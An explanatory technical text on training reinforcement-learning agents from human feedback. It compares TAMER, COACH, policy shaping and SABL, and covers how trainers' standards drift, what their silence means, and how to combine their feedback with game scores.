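Ratings were lower after a strong agent, which didn't happen in the dog experiment. The task may explain the difference, because these people rated whole games and weren't training an agent. When Ramesh and colleagues made the game score visible in a further trial with Pong, the effect of a strong first agent was no longer significant (p = 0.069), though a weak first agent still raised the ratings. Showing trainers the score might therefore help them keep to one standard, but the evidence is weak.

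Ramesh and colleagues also simulated trainers whose rewards shrank as the agent's best score rose. In Breakout, the agent's average score fell from 24.2 to 0.3 when the rewards shrank exponentially after every new record. However, a single, milder reduction halfway through training gave higher scores than undistorted rewards in all four games they tried, so the results are noisy. Shrinking every reward by the same factor also doesn't change which action is best. The agents probably failed because the signal became too weak to learn from, which is a different problem from a trainer praising an action and later punishing it.

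If trainers judge an action against the agent's usual play, their feedback depends on what they think that play is. Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Can you see how I learn?*, interviewed nine people and then surveyed 34 more about recordings of learning agents. The survey used a cleaning robot that moved around a grid and a robot arm that pushed medicine across a table. People judged fairly well how much the agents had learned, but they often assumed the agents reasoned more than they did. One person thought the cleaning robot had divided the room into quadrants, when it was using Q-learning with a simple table of values. People described the agents as choosing by expected outcome 90 times, and as acting at random or by trial and error 49 times.

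Hilpert and colleagues studied observers who couldn't intervene, so they can't show how such beliefs change feedback. But a trainer who mistakes a lucky move for a plan, for example, may stop praising the move before the agent has learned it.

A trainer can also be consistent and still teach badly. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues had 36 people score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played the card game Set. The player must find three cards that are either all alike or all different in each of four features, such as colour and shape. When the robot chose wrongly, some people gave it partial credit for each card that belonged to the solution, some for each feature that satisfied the rule, and most for both. A formula based on these two counts explained 84% of the variation in a typical person's scores.

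Georgiou and colleagues used each person's formula to score millions of simulated moves and trained a separate neural network on each set of scores. On new boards, the networks' accuracy ranged from 3.2% to 100%. The formulas never contradicted themselves, so inconsistency can't explain the differences in accuracy. Part of the reason may be that the matching features depend only on the three chosen cards, whereas predicting how many of those cards belong to the solution requires a network to solve the whole board. The result is also a reason not to pool feedback from several trainers, who may all be consistent but use different scales.

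### COACH: treating feedback as advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues deal with changing standards by doing without a reward model. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), keeps only a policy, whose parameters θ determine the probability of each action. Every signal changes those probabilities directly:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,h\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s,a)}{\pi_\theta(s,a)}$$

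The gradient ∇π is the direction of parameter change that raises the action's probability fastest. Praise moves the parameters in that direction, criticism moves them the opposite way, and silence leaves them unchanged. Dividing by π corrects for the agent taking some actions more often than others.

Suppose the agent has preference scores for "left" and "right" and turns them into probabilities with a softmax. Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. With a step size of 0.5, feedback of +1 for "left" raises its score by 0.25 and lowers the other by 0.25, which makes "left" 62% likely. If "left" had already been 90% likely, the same feedback would have raised it only to about 91%.

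If h equals the advantage, these updates on average move the policy towards a higher expected return, and COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. The same is true if h equals the action value, because the action value and the advantage differ only by the state value, which is the same for every action in a state and cancels out of the average update. Trainers can't see the agent's policy, so they have to estimate it from what the agent does.

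Professional animal trainers give this kind of feedback on purpose. They reward large improvements more than small ones, and they may punish a halfway step once the animal can do better.

In fast games, COACH updates its eligibility trace, e, at every step and applies each signal to the whole trace:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s,a)}{\pi_\theta(s,a)}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,h\,e$$

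The algorithm multiplies the trace by λ, a number from 0 to 1, and adds the latest action. At λ = 0, feedback affects only one action. MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on a wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. For ordinary feedback they set λ to 0.95, which halves an action's share of the credit about every half second. For a special +4 reward they set it to 0.9999, so halving the share takes almost four minutes. The trainer could therefore praise either a brief movement or a long sequence. To allow for reaction time, the algorithm also assigned each signal to the robot's action six steps earlier.

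### COACH and TAMER with simulated trainers

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH, TAMER and Q-learning in a grid of 8 × 5 cells, where the direct route to the goal crossed six cells that the agent should avoid. A program took the trainer's place and gave one of three kinds of feedback:

- **Task feedback** was +5 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering a forbidden cell and 0 otherwise.
- **Action feedback** added +1 for every move that matched an optimal policy.
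- **Improvement feedback** was the advantage of each move over the agent's current policy.

They ran each combination 99 times.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor at λ = 0; reasonable but slower than Q-learning at λ = 0.9 |
| Action | Poor, because of positive circuits | Best | Slightly behind TAMER |
| Improvement | Mostly poor; 14% of runs still failing after 100 episodes | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Best |

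Each algorithm did best with the kind of feedback it was designed for. COACH was more robust than the other two, provided it had a trace when feedback came only at the end.

The 29% figure should be treated with some caution because the TAMER baseline differed from standard TAMER. According to the printed formula, the baseline changed its prediction by αh after each signal, whereas TAMER changes it by α(h − Ĥ). Without the subtraction, the "prediction" is a running total of past feedback. With a step size of 0.2, ten signals of +1 bring the total to 2, and the trainer needs ten signals of −1 to cancel it. TAMER's prediction would reach 0.89 and fall below zero after three signals of −1. Unless the formula is a misprint, the baseline was much slower than TAMER to adjust to new feedback, which is a serious handicap when the feedback keeps changing. It also acted at random a fifth of the time,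 while a normal TAMER agent always takes its top-ranked action.

However, a later test suggests that TAMER has some trouble with this kind of feedback. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) describe TAMER's update with the subtraction included, but TAMER still had difficulty in their 10 × 10 grid when the feedback was the advantage. They ran each agent only ten times and don't say how often TAMER failed.

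### When praise makes an agent forget

The trainer used COACH to teach the wheeled robot five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts. One of these was going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. The trainer first taught the robot what to do near the ball and then what to do near the cylinder. While learning the second part, the robot forgot some of the first and later drifted off course on its way to the ball. The trainer was one of the paper's authors and deliberately gave less praise as the robot improved, a style that suits COACH.

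MacGlashan and colleagues then constructed a case in which TAMER reliably unlearned correct behavior. They taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large signal. Next they taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded this once, it moved forward.

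Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Say the model predicts feedback of 5 for "stay" and 2 for "forward", the step size is 0.8, and the trainer gives a single +1 for staying. The new prediction for "stay" is

$$5 + 0.8\times(1-5) = 1.8$$

"Forward", at 2, now has the higher prediction. The trainer meant +1 as praise, but it lowered the model's prediction for the other action, which had been 5.

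With the recommended step size of 0.01, the prediction would drop only to 4.96, and pushing it below 2 would take 138 single rewards. But the step size applies to each weight separately. If many features are active at once, the small changes to their weights add up, and one signal can move the prediction a long way. This may have happened on the robot, which used many features from its camera image.

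COACH doesn't have this problem, since any positive signal makes the action more likely. A programmer who wants to keep a reward model could count all praise as +1, however often the trainer presses the key. The predictions then shouldn't rise much above 1, so another +1 can't lower them much. But the trainer can no longer mark some actions as especially good.

Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards, so they gave recent feedback more weight. Shah and colleagues explain why this could work even if the feedback reflects an action's advantage. The best action in every state has the highest advantage, so an agent that keeps up with the advantages as they change can choose the action with the highest one.

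The model learns about an action only when the trainer judges it. In the example, the trainer had become stricter but had rated only "stay" by the new standard, so "forward" still had its 2 from before. A larger step size makes such mismatches worse because a single new rating can outweigh many old ones, but a smaller step size leaves outdated ratings in place for longer. There is still no general rule for this trade-off, and Bahrpeyma describes the relationship between how fast a reward signal adapts and how stable the learner is as unresolved.

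### Where COACH can go wrong

COACH's guarantee depends on the trainer giving advantages or action values. Shah and colleagues examined trainers who instead give the immediate reward for each step, or 1 for correct actions and 0 for the rest. COACH still converges, but possibly to a poor policy, because it in effect sets the discount factor γ to 1.

In the example, going left leads to rewards of about 4 and then 10, while going right leads to 10 at once. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, so right is better when γ is below 0.6, but COACH learns to go left whatever γ is.

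Shah and colleagues corrected this in E-COACH (episodic COACH), which multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began. It also keeps every action of the episode in the trace at full strength. They prove that E-COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback. For immediate rewards and advantages, however, the proof guarantees only a local optimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the policy may not be optimal.

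The factor γᵗ makes the agent learn very slowly about anything that happens late in an episode. At γ = 0.9, feedback on the fiftieth step counts about half a percent as much as feedback on the first. The proof for correct-or-incorrect feedback also assumes that the signals continue forever. If they stop at the goal, an agent with γ = 0.9 that is one step away can earn 1 by finishing or 4.74 by repeatedly stepping away and coming back, which is a positive circuit. Shah and colleagues didn't see this failure in their grid, where E-COACH did well with all three kinds of feedback.

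Deep COACH, the version that Arumugam and colleagues tested in Minecraft, keeps learning from old feedback, as Deep TAMER does. It stores windows of up to ten steps, and each window ends with a signal from the trainer. It gives more weight to actions that the agent is more likely to take now than when it took them, which corrects for changes in the agent's policy but not for changes in the trainer's standards.

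Deep COACH also rewards the agent for keeping its action probabilities close to equal, so that a few signals can change its preferred action. The two trainers taught each task with fewer than 100 signals and gave less feedback as the agent improved. Deep COACH sometimes forgot part of what it had learned, but it usually recovered after a few more updates.

### Policy shaping: treating inconsistency as noise

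A third approach accepts that trainers make mistakes and asks how far to trust them. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed treating each signal as a "right" or "wrong" label for the action. They assume that every label is correct with the same probability C, which they call the consistency of the feedback. If Δ is the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals, the probability that the action is right is

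$$P=\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With C = 0.8 and two more approvals than disapprovals, this probability is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. With a less reliable trainer, at C = 0.55, the same feedback gives only 0.60. At C = 0.5 the labels are random, so the probability stays at 0.5.

The agent also learns from the game's own score, which gives it a second estimate of how likely each action is to be the best. It multiplies the two estimates and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if there are two actions and only one is right, and the first has a probability of 0.3 based on the score and 0.94 based on the feedback, its combined probability is 0.87.

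Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping in small versions of Pac-Man (a 5 × 5 grid with one ghost) and Frogger (a 4 × 4 grid with two cars). A program gave the feedback, so they could control how often it came and how often it was right. They compared policy shaping with three other methods. The strongest was action biasing, which converts feedback into bonus points and adds them to the action values when the agent chooses. The table shows the gain over an agent that learned from the score alone, as a share of the maximum possible reward over 300 games. Negative numbers mean the feedback made the agent do worse.

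| Simulated feedback | Pac-Man: policy shaping | Pac-Man: action biasing | Frogger: policy shaping | Frogger: action biasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, always right | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| One action in ten, always right | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Every action, right 55% of the time | −0.01 | −0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Half of all actions, right 80% of the time | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

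(The paper's table appears to swap the settings of the two middle cases. The rows here follow its text and learning curves.)

Policy shaping did better in six of the eight comparisons and never did much worse than learning without feedback. Action biasing, by contrast, did serious harm in Pac-Man when the feedback was barely better than chance. Griffith and colleagues had tuned action biasing for perfect feedback, and they point out that other settings might have worked better.

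The programmer still has to guess C. When the true value was 0.8 and the agent assumed 0.55, the feedback hardly helped. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that an overestimate can lead to a bad policy, especially if feedback is rare. At C = 1, the agent is certain after one signal, even if that signal was a mistake.

C describes the trainer, not the game, so it doesn't need retuning for a larger game. In a 6 × 6 Frogger with 33,360 states, policy shaping still helped, while the other three methods made almost no difference with their old settings.

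In a later test, agents scored higher with human feedback than with feedback from a program. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, had 26 people judge recorded moves in Pac-Man and set C to 0.7. On two boards, agents using the human feedback averaged 462 and 413 points over 1,000 games of learning. Agents averaged 444 and 372 with feedback from a program based on one winning strategy, and 426 and 354 with no feedback. The program gave negative feedback on good moves outside that strategy, while people recognised several ways to win.

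Everyone judged the same recordings, so the agent couldn't improve in response to their feedback and lead them to raise their standards. We therefore don't know how policy shaping copes when a trainer's standards change, but there is reason to expect it to cope badly. Suppose a trainer approves a move five times while the agent is a beginner, then disapproves of it three times once the agent has improved. Approvals still outnumber disapprovals by two, so at C = 0.8 the agent is 94% sure that the move is right, although the trainer now thinks it's wrong. Cederborg and colleagues mention a related weakness, which is that the formula treats every mistake as independent, although someone who misjudges a move once is likely to misjudge it again.

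The original method also keeps a separate count for each action in each state, which is impractical with screen images. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replaced the counts with a neural network that generalises between states and treats whether an action is optimal as a hidden variable. On average, their method matched or beat the comparison methods in simulations.

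### A test for drift

The right remedy depends on whether a trainer is making random slips, judging the agent against its recent play or changing their mind about the task. If the programmer can save and restore the game, a short test can help to tell these apart:

1. In the first few minutes, save about 20 moves that the trainer has judged, half praised and half criticised, together with the game state before each one.
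2. A few minutes later, restore each state during normal play, make the agent repeat the move and record the new feedback.
3. Do the same near the end of the session, in a different order.

Repeating the moves in the live game is better than showing recordings of them, because a trainer may judge a recording without thinking about how the agent plays now. Moves that get no response should be left out.

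The agreement between the first two ratings gives an estimate of C. If each rating is right with probability C, independently of the other, two ratings agree with probability a = C² + (1 − C)², which gives

$$C=\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

If 14 of the 20 pairs agree, a is 0.7 and C is about 0.82. This estimate is rough because there are so few moves, and the true value of C could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.95. The estimate will also be too high if the trainer keeps making the same mistakes.

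Comparing the second and third ratings of each move can reveal drift. The first ratings are less suitable because they determined which moves were saved, and a move that the trainer praised by accident will probably get a lower rating next time even if the trainer's standards haven't changed. Suppose 12 moves got a different rating the third time, and 10 of those ratings were lower. If slips were equally likely in both directions, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time, so the trainer has probably become stricter.

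To test whether the agent's progress caused the change, the programmer can load an early version of the agent, let the trainer watch it play badly for a minute or two, and then replay the saved moves once more.

| Result | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings change about equally often in both directions | Random slips | Use a smaller step size and more feedback, or policy shaping with the estimated C |
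| Ratings fall during the session but recover after the early agent plays | The trainer judges moves against the agent's current play | Use COACH, or compare only signals that the trainer gave close together in time |
| Ratings fall or rise and stay there | The trainer has changed their mind about the task | Discard the early feedback and refit the model |

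## Checking whether the trainer is paying attention

A test for drift only works on moves that the trainer responds to, and trainers often don't respond. The 26 people who judged recorded Pac-Man moves for Cederborg and colleagues gave no answer about 30% of the time, even though Pac-Man stood still after each move to give them time. A silent trainer may be content, undecided, distracted or gone, and the agent receives the same zero in every case.

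In their maze experiments, Arakawa and colleagues simulated signals going missing with a fixed probability and the trainer leaving permanently at some point. Signals that go missing at random slow the agent down but don't mislead it, because good and bad moves are equally likely to lose their signals. Real trainers often choose when to stay silent, and in those cases their silence carries information.

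### How learning methods treat silence

TAMER and COACH both skip moves that get no feedback, so the agent learns nothing from the trainer's silence but keeps what it has already learned if the trainer stops responding. MacGlashan and colleagues use the term "diminishing returns" for gradually reducing praise as the agent improves, and point out that this removes the need to switch the agent from training to normal use.

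Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, introduced an algorithm that does. They had dog trainers in mind, who often reward good behaviour with treats and ignore the rest. To a dog trained this way, a missing treat means that it did the wrong thing. Their algorithm, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), uses three probabilities to describe a trainer:

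- ε is the chance that the trainer misjudges an action.
- μ⁺ is the chance that the trainer stays silent after an action they consider right.
- μ⁻ is the chance that the trainer stays silent after an action they consider wrong.

The probability of silence then depends on whether the action was really right:

$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{right})=(1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-, \qquad P(\text{silence}\mid\text{wrong})=\varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

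Suppose an agent has four possible actions, one of which is right, and no idea which. It tries one and the trainer doesn't respond. Take ε = 0.05 and a trainer who mostly gives praise, with μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9. Silence has a probability of 0.14 if the action was right and 0.86 if it was wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action is right falls from 25% to

$$\frac{0.25\times0.14}{0.25\times0.14+0.75\times0.86}\approx 5\%$$

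The same silence means something else from another trainer.

| Trainer's strategy | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Chance that the action is right, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5% |
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25% (no change) |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 67% |

An explicit reward would raise the chance to 86% whatever the strategy, and an explicit punishment would lower it to about 2%. Silence from a reward-focused trainer is therefore only slightly weaker evidence than a punishment.

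### Learning what a trainer's silence means

The programmer has to give SABL the values of μ⁺ and μ⁻, which vary a lot between people. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015), Loftin, Peng and colleagues classified 227 training sessions by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the right actions and more than half of the wrong ones. They found that 125 sessions were reward-focused, 93 were balanced and 6 were punishment-focused, while in 3 the trainer rarely responded to anything. The trainers were volunteers, many of them recruited from dog-training groups. Among paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 446 of 519 sessions were balanced and only 59 were reward-focused.

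An extended version, I-SABL, estimates the strategy during training. If explicit feedback has already shown which actions are right in some situations, the algorithm can check how often the trainer was silent after right and wrong actions there. For each situation it then picks the action with the highest value of

$$\kappa\,(n_+-n_-)+\beta\,n_0$$

where n₊, n₋ and n₀ count the rewards, punishments and silences that followed the action. The weight κ is positive. β is positive if this trainer seems to stay silent after right actions, negative if after wrong ones, and close to zero if silence looks uninformative.

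Loftin and colleagues tested both algorithms with volunteers who taught an animated dog to chase rats coming from 12 points around the screen. In the first study, the dog learned the whole task in 53% of sessions with SABL, 17% with an algorithm modelled on TAMER and 19% with one modelled on Cobot. These results don't measure the value of silence, because they had set SABL to assume a balanced trainer, which makes it ignore silence as TAMER does. SABL's lead must come from other differences. For example, SABL counted only the last signal for each action, so a trainer could correct a mistake, while the other two added all the signals together.

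The second study is better evidence. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL, and the two differed mainly in how they treated silence. However, only 26 people completed any training, and 59 of their 83 sessions were reward-focused throughout. I-SABL would have less to gain from trainers who respond to almost everything.

Loftin and colleagues used simulated trainers to test what happens when the programmer guesses wrong. In a grid world with 192 possible tasks, they counted the steps each algorithm needed to identify the task being taught.

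| Algorithm | Balanced trainer | Reward-focused trainer | Punishment-focused trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-SABL | 44 | 69 | 76 |
| SABL, assuming a balanced trainer | 47 | 153 | 191 |
| SABL, assuming a reward-focused trainer | 67 | 65 | Failed in most runs |
| SABL, assuming a punishment-focused trainer | 66 | Failed in most runs | 51 |

When the trainer had a one-sided strategy, ignoring silence roughly doubled the training time, but interpreting silence as the opposite of what the trainer meant usually prevented learning. So ignoring silence is safer if the programmer knows nothing about the trainer and can't estimate the strategy. These trainers followed SABL's own model exactly, which no person does.

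The model also doesn't account for a trainer who stops watching. In the example with four actions, suppose a reward-focused trainer praises an action once and then walks away. The agent assigns that action an 86% probability of being correct and repeats it. The probability drops to 51% after one silence and 14% after two, so the agent abandons the action it was taught. The same thing would happen if the trainer stayed but stopped praising an action the agent had mastered. I-SABL might eventually infer that silence is no longer informative, but it assumes the trainer uses one strategy for the whole session. In the first volunteer study, trainers changed strategy between the first and second halves of about 15% of sessions, most often from reward-focused to balanced.

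### What silence meant in Pac-Man

Cederborg and colleagues tried to control what silence meant by telling teachers how Pac-Man would interpret it. All 26 teachers first judged two five-minute recordings with no instruction about silence. Then half were told that silence would mean Pac-Man had made no mistake, and the other half that it would mean Pac-Man could have done better. They judged the same recordings again, mirrored left to right so they would look new. The scores are again averages over 1,000 games of policy shaping.

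| Instruction | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
| Silence means Pac-Man could have done better | 459 | 410 |
| Silence means no mistake | 447 | 371 |

Telling people that silence meant approval made their feedback less useful. Tiredness is an unlikely cause, because the other half of the participants judged the recordings equally late in the session and their agents did almost as well as before. People who think silence counts as approval probably press the approval key less, so an agent that ignores silence has fewer good moves to copy.

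In a second analysis, Cederborg and colleagues kept the feedback from the first round and changed only how the agent interpreted silence. Treating silence as approval worked best on both boards. It even worked best for the group told that silence would count as criticism, which is surprising if silence expresses what the teacher thinks.

They found a likely explanation by running the agent with no human judgements. An agent that counted every recorded move as good did significantly better than one that counted every move as bad. The experimenters had played the recorded games and won some of them, whereas a random player almost always dies. Counting silence as approval therefore steers the agent towards moves from fairly competent play, whatever the teacher meant. The same rule could do harm with a beginner agent whose moves are mostly bad.

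### Why feedback falls away

Trainers also give less feedback as a session goes on. In the first Tetris experiment, the total feedback per game rose until the third game, roughly in line with the length of the games. It then fell sharply, although the games stayed about the same length. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* reports the same decline in several other studies and adds that the share of positive feedback tends to fall too.

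Fatigue, diminishing returns, or satisfaction with an agent that now plays acceptably would each produce this pattern. Most of the Tetris trainers said they stopped because they couldn't improve the agent any further, which is closer to resignation than to satisfaction.

The Tetris data can't separate these explanations, partly because Knox and Stone plotted the summed strength of the feedback. A trainer who presses a key once instead of three times lowers that total as much as one who skips two moves out of three. Data on how trainers respond to mistakes would help, because a tired trainer should overlook good and bad moves alike, but a satisfied one should start pressing keys again when the agent plays badly.

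### Two experiments on feedback frequency

*How humans teach agents* comes close to testing this. Knox and colleagues first asked whether people give less feedback when they know they are teaching, since a teacher might stop as soon as the agent seems good enough. They told 27 students that the Tetris agent was learning from them and another 30 that they were criticising a recording. Across 720 placements, the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or in how well their agents played. In a Bayesian analysis, the odds favoured no difference by more than four to one on both measures. Programmers therefore have no reason to deceive trainers about their role. But the supposed recording was a live agent that responded to the key presses, so some of the second group may have guessed that they were teaching it.

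These students gave a lot of feedback, so in the next experiment Knox and colleagues asked trainers to press a key "if you feel it is necessary", rather than if the agent had made a good or bad move. Feedback became less frequent, even for a nearly identical agent. This wasn't a randomised comparison, but it suggests that a few words in the instructions can change how often the agent gets no feedback.

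The second experiment used an agent that played worse when its trainer stopped responding. It kept a running average of how often the trainer responded, with nearly all the weight on the last few placements. After a long run of responses, one placement without a response lowered this average from 1 to 0.2. The agent then became more likely to choose a placement it ranked lower, sometimes the worst. Thirty trainers trained this agent. Another 30 trained an agent whose bad moves depended on when a different trainer stopped responding, and 19 trained an ordinary agent that always chose its top-ranked placement.

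The bad moves didn't significantly change how often trainers responded, and the ordinary agents learned to play better. Knox and colleagues also looked only at trainers whose agents had learned to clear more than ten lines a game, because a deliberate mistake isn't noticeable in an agent that already plays badly. In this subset, trainers gave feedback most often to the agent that reacted to their silence. The difference from the ordinary agent was only marginally significant (p < 0.1), with 10 trainers compared to 16.

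The subset is also biased because it depends on how training went. People who succeed with an agent that keeps making deliberate mistakes may be unusually diligent trainers who would have given any agent more feedback. The result weakly supports the idea that quiet trainers are often still watching.

The agent's rule had a more basic flaw: it reacted to one or two silent moves, so it punished a satisfied trainer as readily as an inattentive one. More feedback also helps little if its quality suffers. In the simulations in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), the consistency of a trainer's advice affected the results much more than its frequency, and frequent bad advice made them slightly worse.

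### Showing the trainer a graph

Showing trainers how the agent is doing is a less disruptive way to keep them involved. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015), people trained Tetris agents online, as often as they liked within a week. Of the 51 trainers analysed, 16 saw a bar graph above the board showing the lines cleared in each game, 19 saw a graph of the agent's uncertainty about each placement, and 16 saw no graph.

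| Measure | No graph | Lines cleared | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | 1 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Placements during training | 1 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Number of key presses | 1 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Lines per game after training | 926.5 | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

(The first three rows are multiples of the group without a graph.)

People gave significantly more feedback when they saw either graph. Li and colleagues conclude that only the graph of lines cleared improved the agents and that the uncertainty graph made them worse. The averages are consistent with this, but neither group's final score differed significantly from that of the group without a graph (p = 0.27 and p = 0.24). The study reliably shows that displays change how much people train, but not that either display changes how well the agent ends up playing.

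There is still good reason to be wary of the uncertainty graph, because a trainer could shorten its bar by pressing keys at random. The bar measured how far the current board was from the three most similar boards that had received feedback, so any key press made it shorter, whether or not the judgement was correct.

To test whether random key presses could explain the low scores, Li and colleagues took the feedback from trainers without a graph and replaced some of the silences with random praise or criticism. Replacing a quarter of them lowered both the agents' scores and their measured uncertainty to about the level of the uncertainty group. Random key presses could therefore explain the result, but the simulation can't show that people pressed keys at random. It also shows why agents do better when trainers with nothing to say stay silent instead of responding out of obligation.

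The group that saw the lines cleared, by contrast, trained for 2.2 times as long but saw 5.7 times as many placements, so their games must have run more than twice as fast. They also pressed keys less often per placement than the group without a graph. Perhaps they sped up the game to watch the score rise and stepped in only when something went wrong. If so, they gave less feedback more because they were satisfied with the play than because they weren't paying attention.

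### Measuring attention separately

A system can use a separate signal for attention instead of inferring it from key presses. In *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018) gave a robot an input that showed whether anyone was watching. While someone watched, the robot chose actions the person hadn't yet seen for half its moves and actions they had approved for the other half. When nobody watched, it kept to approved actions where it could.

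In simulation, a robot had to push a cup to a spot at the edge of a table. When the trainer watched only 20 of 100 attempts, the robot collected 44% more reward over the whole run than with ordinary policy shaping. The gain shrank to 26% when the trainer watched half the time and to 6% when they always watched.

The test with a real robot was inconclusive. Ten people provided usable data, and the two methods scored about the same over the 20 attempts in the laboratory (p = 0.79). The researchers also decided in advance when people would watch and sent them behind a curtain the rest of the time, so the robot never had to detect attention. *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, by Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, presents a later version for people who are doing something else at the same time. It can ask for feedback but is designed not to interrupt too often.

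### Running a session

None of these studies varied the length of a session, so any limit is partly a guess. In Li and colleagues' experiment, nearly all the improvement came within the first 600 placements. All the trainers without a graph had stopped by 2,800 placements, while some who saw the uncertainty graph were still giving feedback after 6,000. It makes sense to test a saved copy of the agent every few minutes and end the session when its score levels off, even if the trainer is willing to continue. Blocks of about fifteen minutes, as in the Tetris and Bowling experiments, are a reasonable starting point.

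Trainers should be able to pause the game and change its speed. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues) describes a Tetris program that had keys for both and flashed the screen blue or red to confirm each feedback signal. Without confirmation, a missed key press looks the same as no feedback. A third feedback key, meaning "I saw it and have no opinion", would distinguish an undecided trainer from an absent one. Apparently nobody has tested this with TAMER, but Cederborg and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a separate encouragement button made people less likely to use the feedback buttons for encouragement.

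If the screen has room for a graph, the graph should show the score. Programmers should also be careful with sounds and animations. In Loftin and colleagues' experiments, 24% of sessions were reward-focused when the dog cried out after a punishment, compared with 10–14% without the sound. The difference wasn't significant, but a trainer who avoids punishing the dog because it whimpers will be silent after more of its mistakes.

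The log should contain the time of every action and key press, the feedback the model predicted for each action, and every pause or change of speed. The programmer can use the predictions to compare how often the trainer responds to good moves and to obvious mistakes. The signs below follow from the explanations above, but no experiment has tested them together.

| Trainer | Response to good moves | Response to obvious mistakes | Other signs |
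|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Declines as the agent improves | About as frequent as before | Reaction times stay the same |
| Undecided | Depends on the move | About as frequent as before | Silence mostly when the best options have similar predictions |
| Tired or distracted | Declines | Declines too | Slower reactions, or long gaps between bursts of feedback |
| Gone | None | None | No use of the pause or speed keys |

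A trainer's current behaviour has to be compared with their own behaviour early in the session. Reward-focused trainers hardly ever respond to mistakes, so a better sign of their attention is whether they start praising the agent again when it recovers from one.

If a good agent makes too few mistakes to show whether the trainer is watching, the program can insert one after a long silence. These deliberate mistakes should be rare, because the agents in *How humans teach agents* learned poorly when they made them often. A trainer who used to object to 70% of obvious mistakes would miss three in a row less than 3% of the time if they were still watching as closely. After three misses, the program should pause the game and ask whether anyone is there. If no answer comes, the programmer should treat the period since the last key press as absence and leave it out of any estimate of what the trainer's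 silence means.

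## Continuing after the trainer leaves and using the game's own score

A TAMER agent stops improving when its trainer leaves, because nothing else changes its reward model. If the game keeps score, the agent can keep learning from the environment reward. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the two signals complement each other. Human feedback is rich in information because trainers can judge an action soon after it happens, but they make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. Environment reward contains less information but is flawless, since it defines what good play is. A chess program, for example, may get a reward of 0 for every move until the game ends, when the result determines its reward.

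In Tetris, TAMER agents learned within a few games but stopped far below the level that programs learning from the score eventually reached. An agent that uses both the trainer's evaluations and the score could learn quickly at first and then improve beyond what the trainer's evaluations alone could achieve. Knox and Stone expected the largest gains in games where an agent has to explore for a long time before any reward separates good actions from bad ones.

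### Eight ways to combine the signals

Knox and Stone called the combination TAMER+RL. They took two reward models from the Mountain Car experiment, one from an average trainer and one from the best of the 19. A Sarsa agent then attempted the hill 500 times, learning action values from the score with help from one of these models. The models stayed fixed, as they would after a trainer left.

The methods differ in where they use the predicted feedback Ĥ. In most of them, a number β sets how much Ĥ counts. For reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing, β shrank by 2% after each attempt, so it halved about every 34 attempts.

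| Method | Use of the reward model | Total reward compared with Sarsa alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds βĤ to the environment reward | Better |
| Extra feature | Gives Ĥ to the agent as one more feature of each action | Worse |
| Initial values | Trains the action values to match Ĥ before the first attempt | Small, inconsistent gain |
| Q augmentation | Adds βĤ to the action values, both to choose actions and to update the values | Better |
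| Extra action | Adds "do what the TAMER agent would do" to the list of actions | Better with the best trainer's model, much worse with the other |
| Action biasing | Adds βĤ to the action values only when choosing an action | Best |
| Control sharing | Takes the TAMER agent's action with probability β | Second best |
| State-based shaping | Rewards moves to states where the best action has higher predicted feedback | Little effect |

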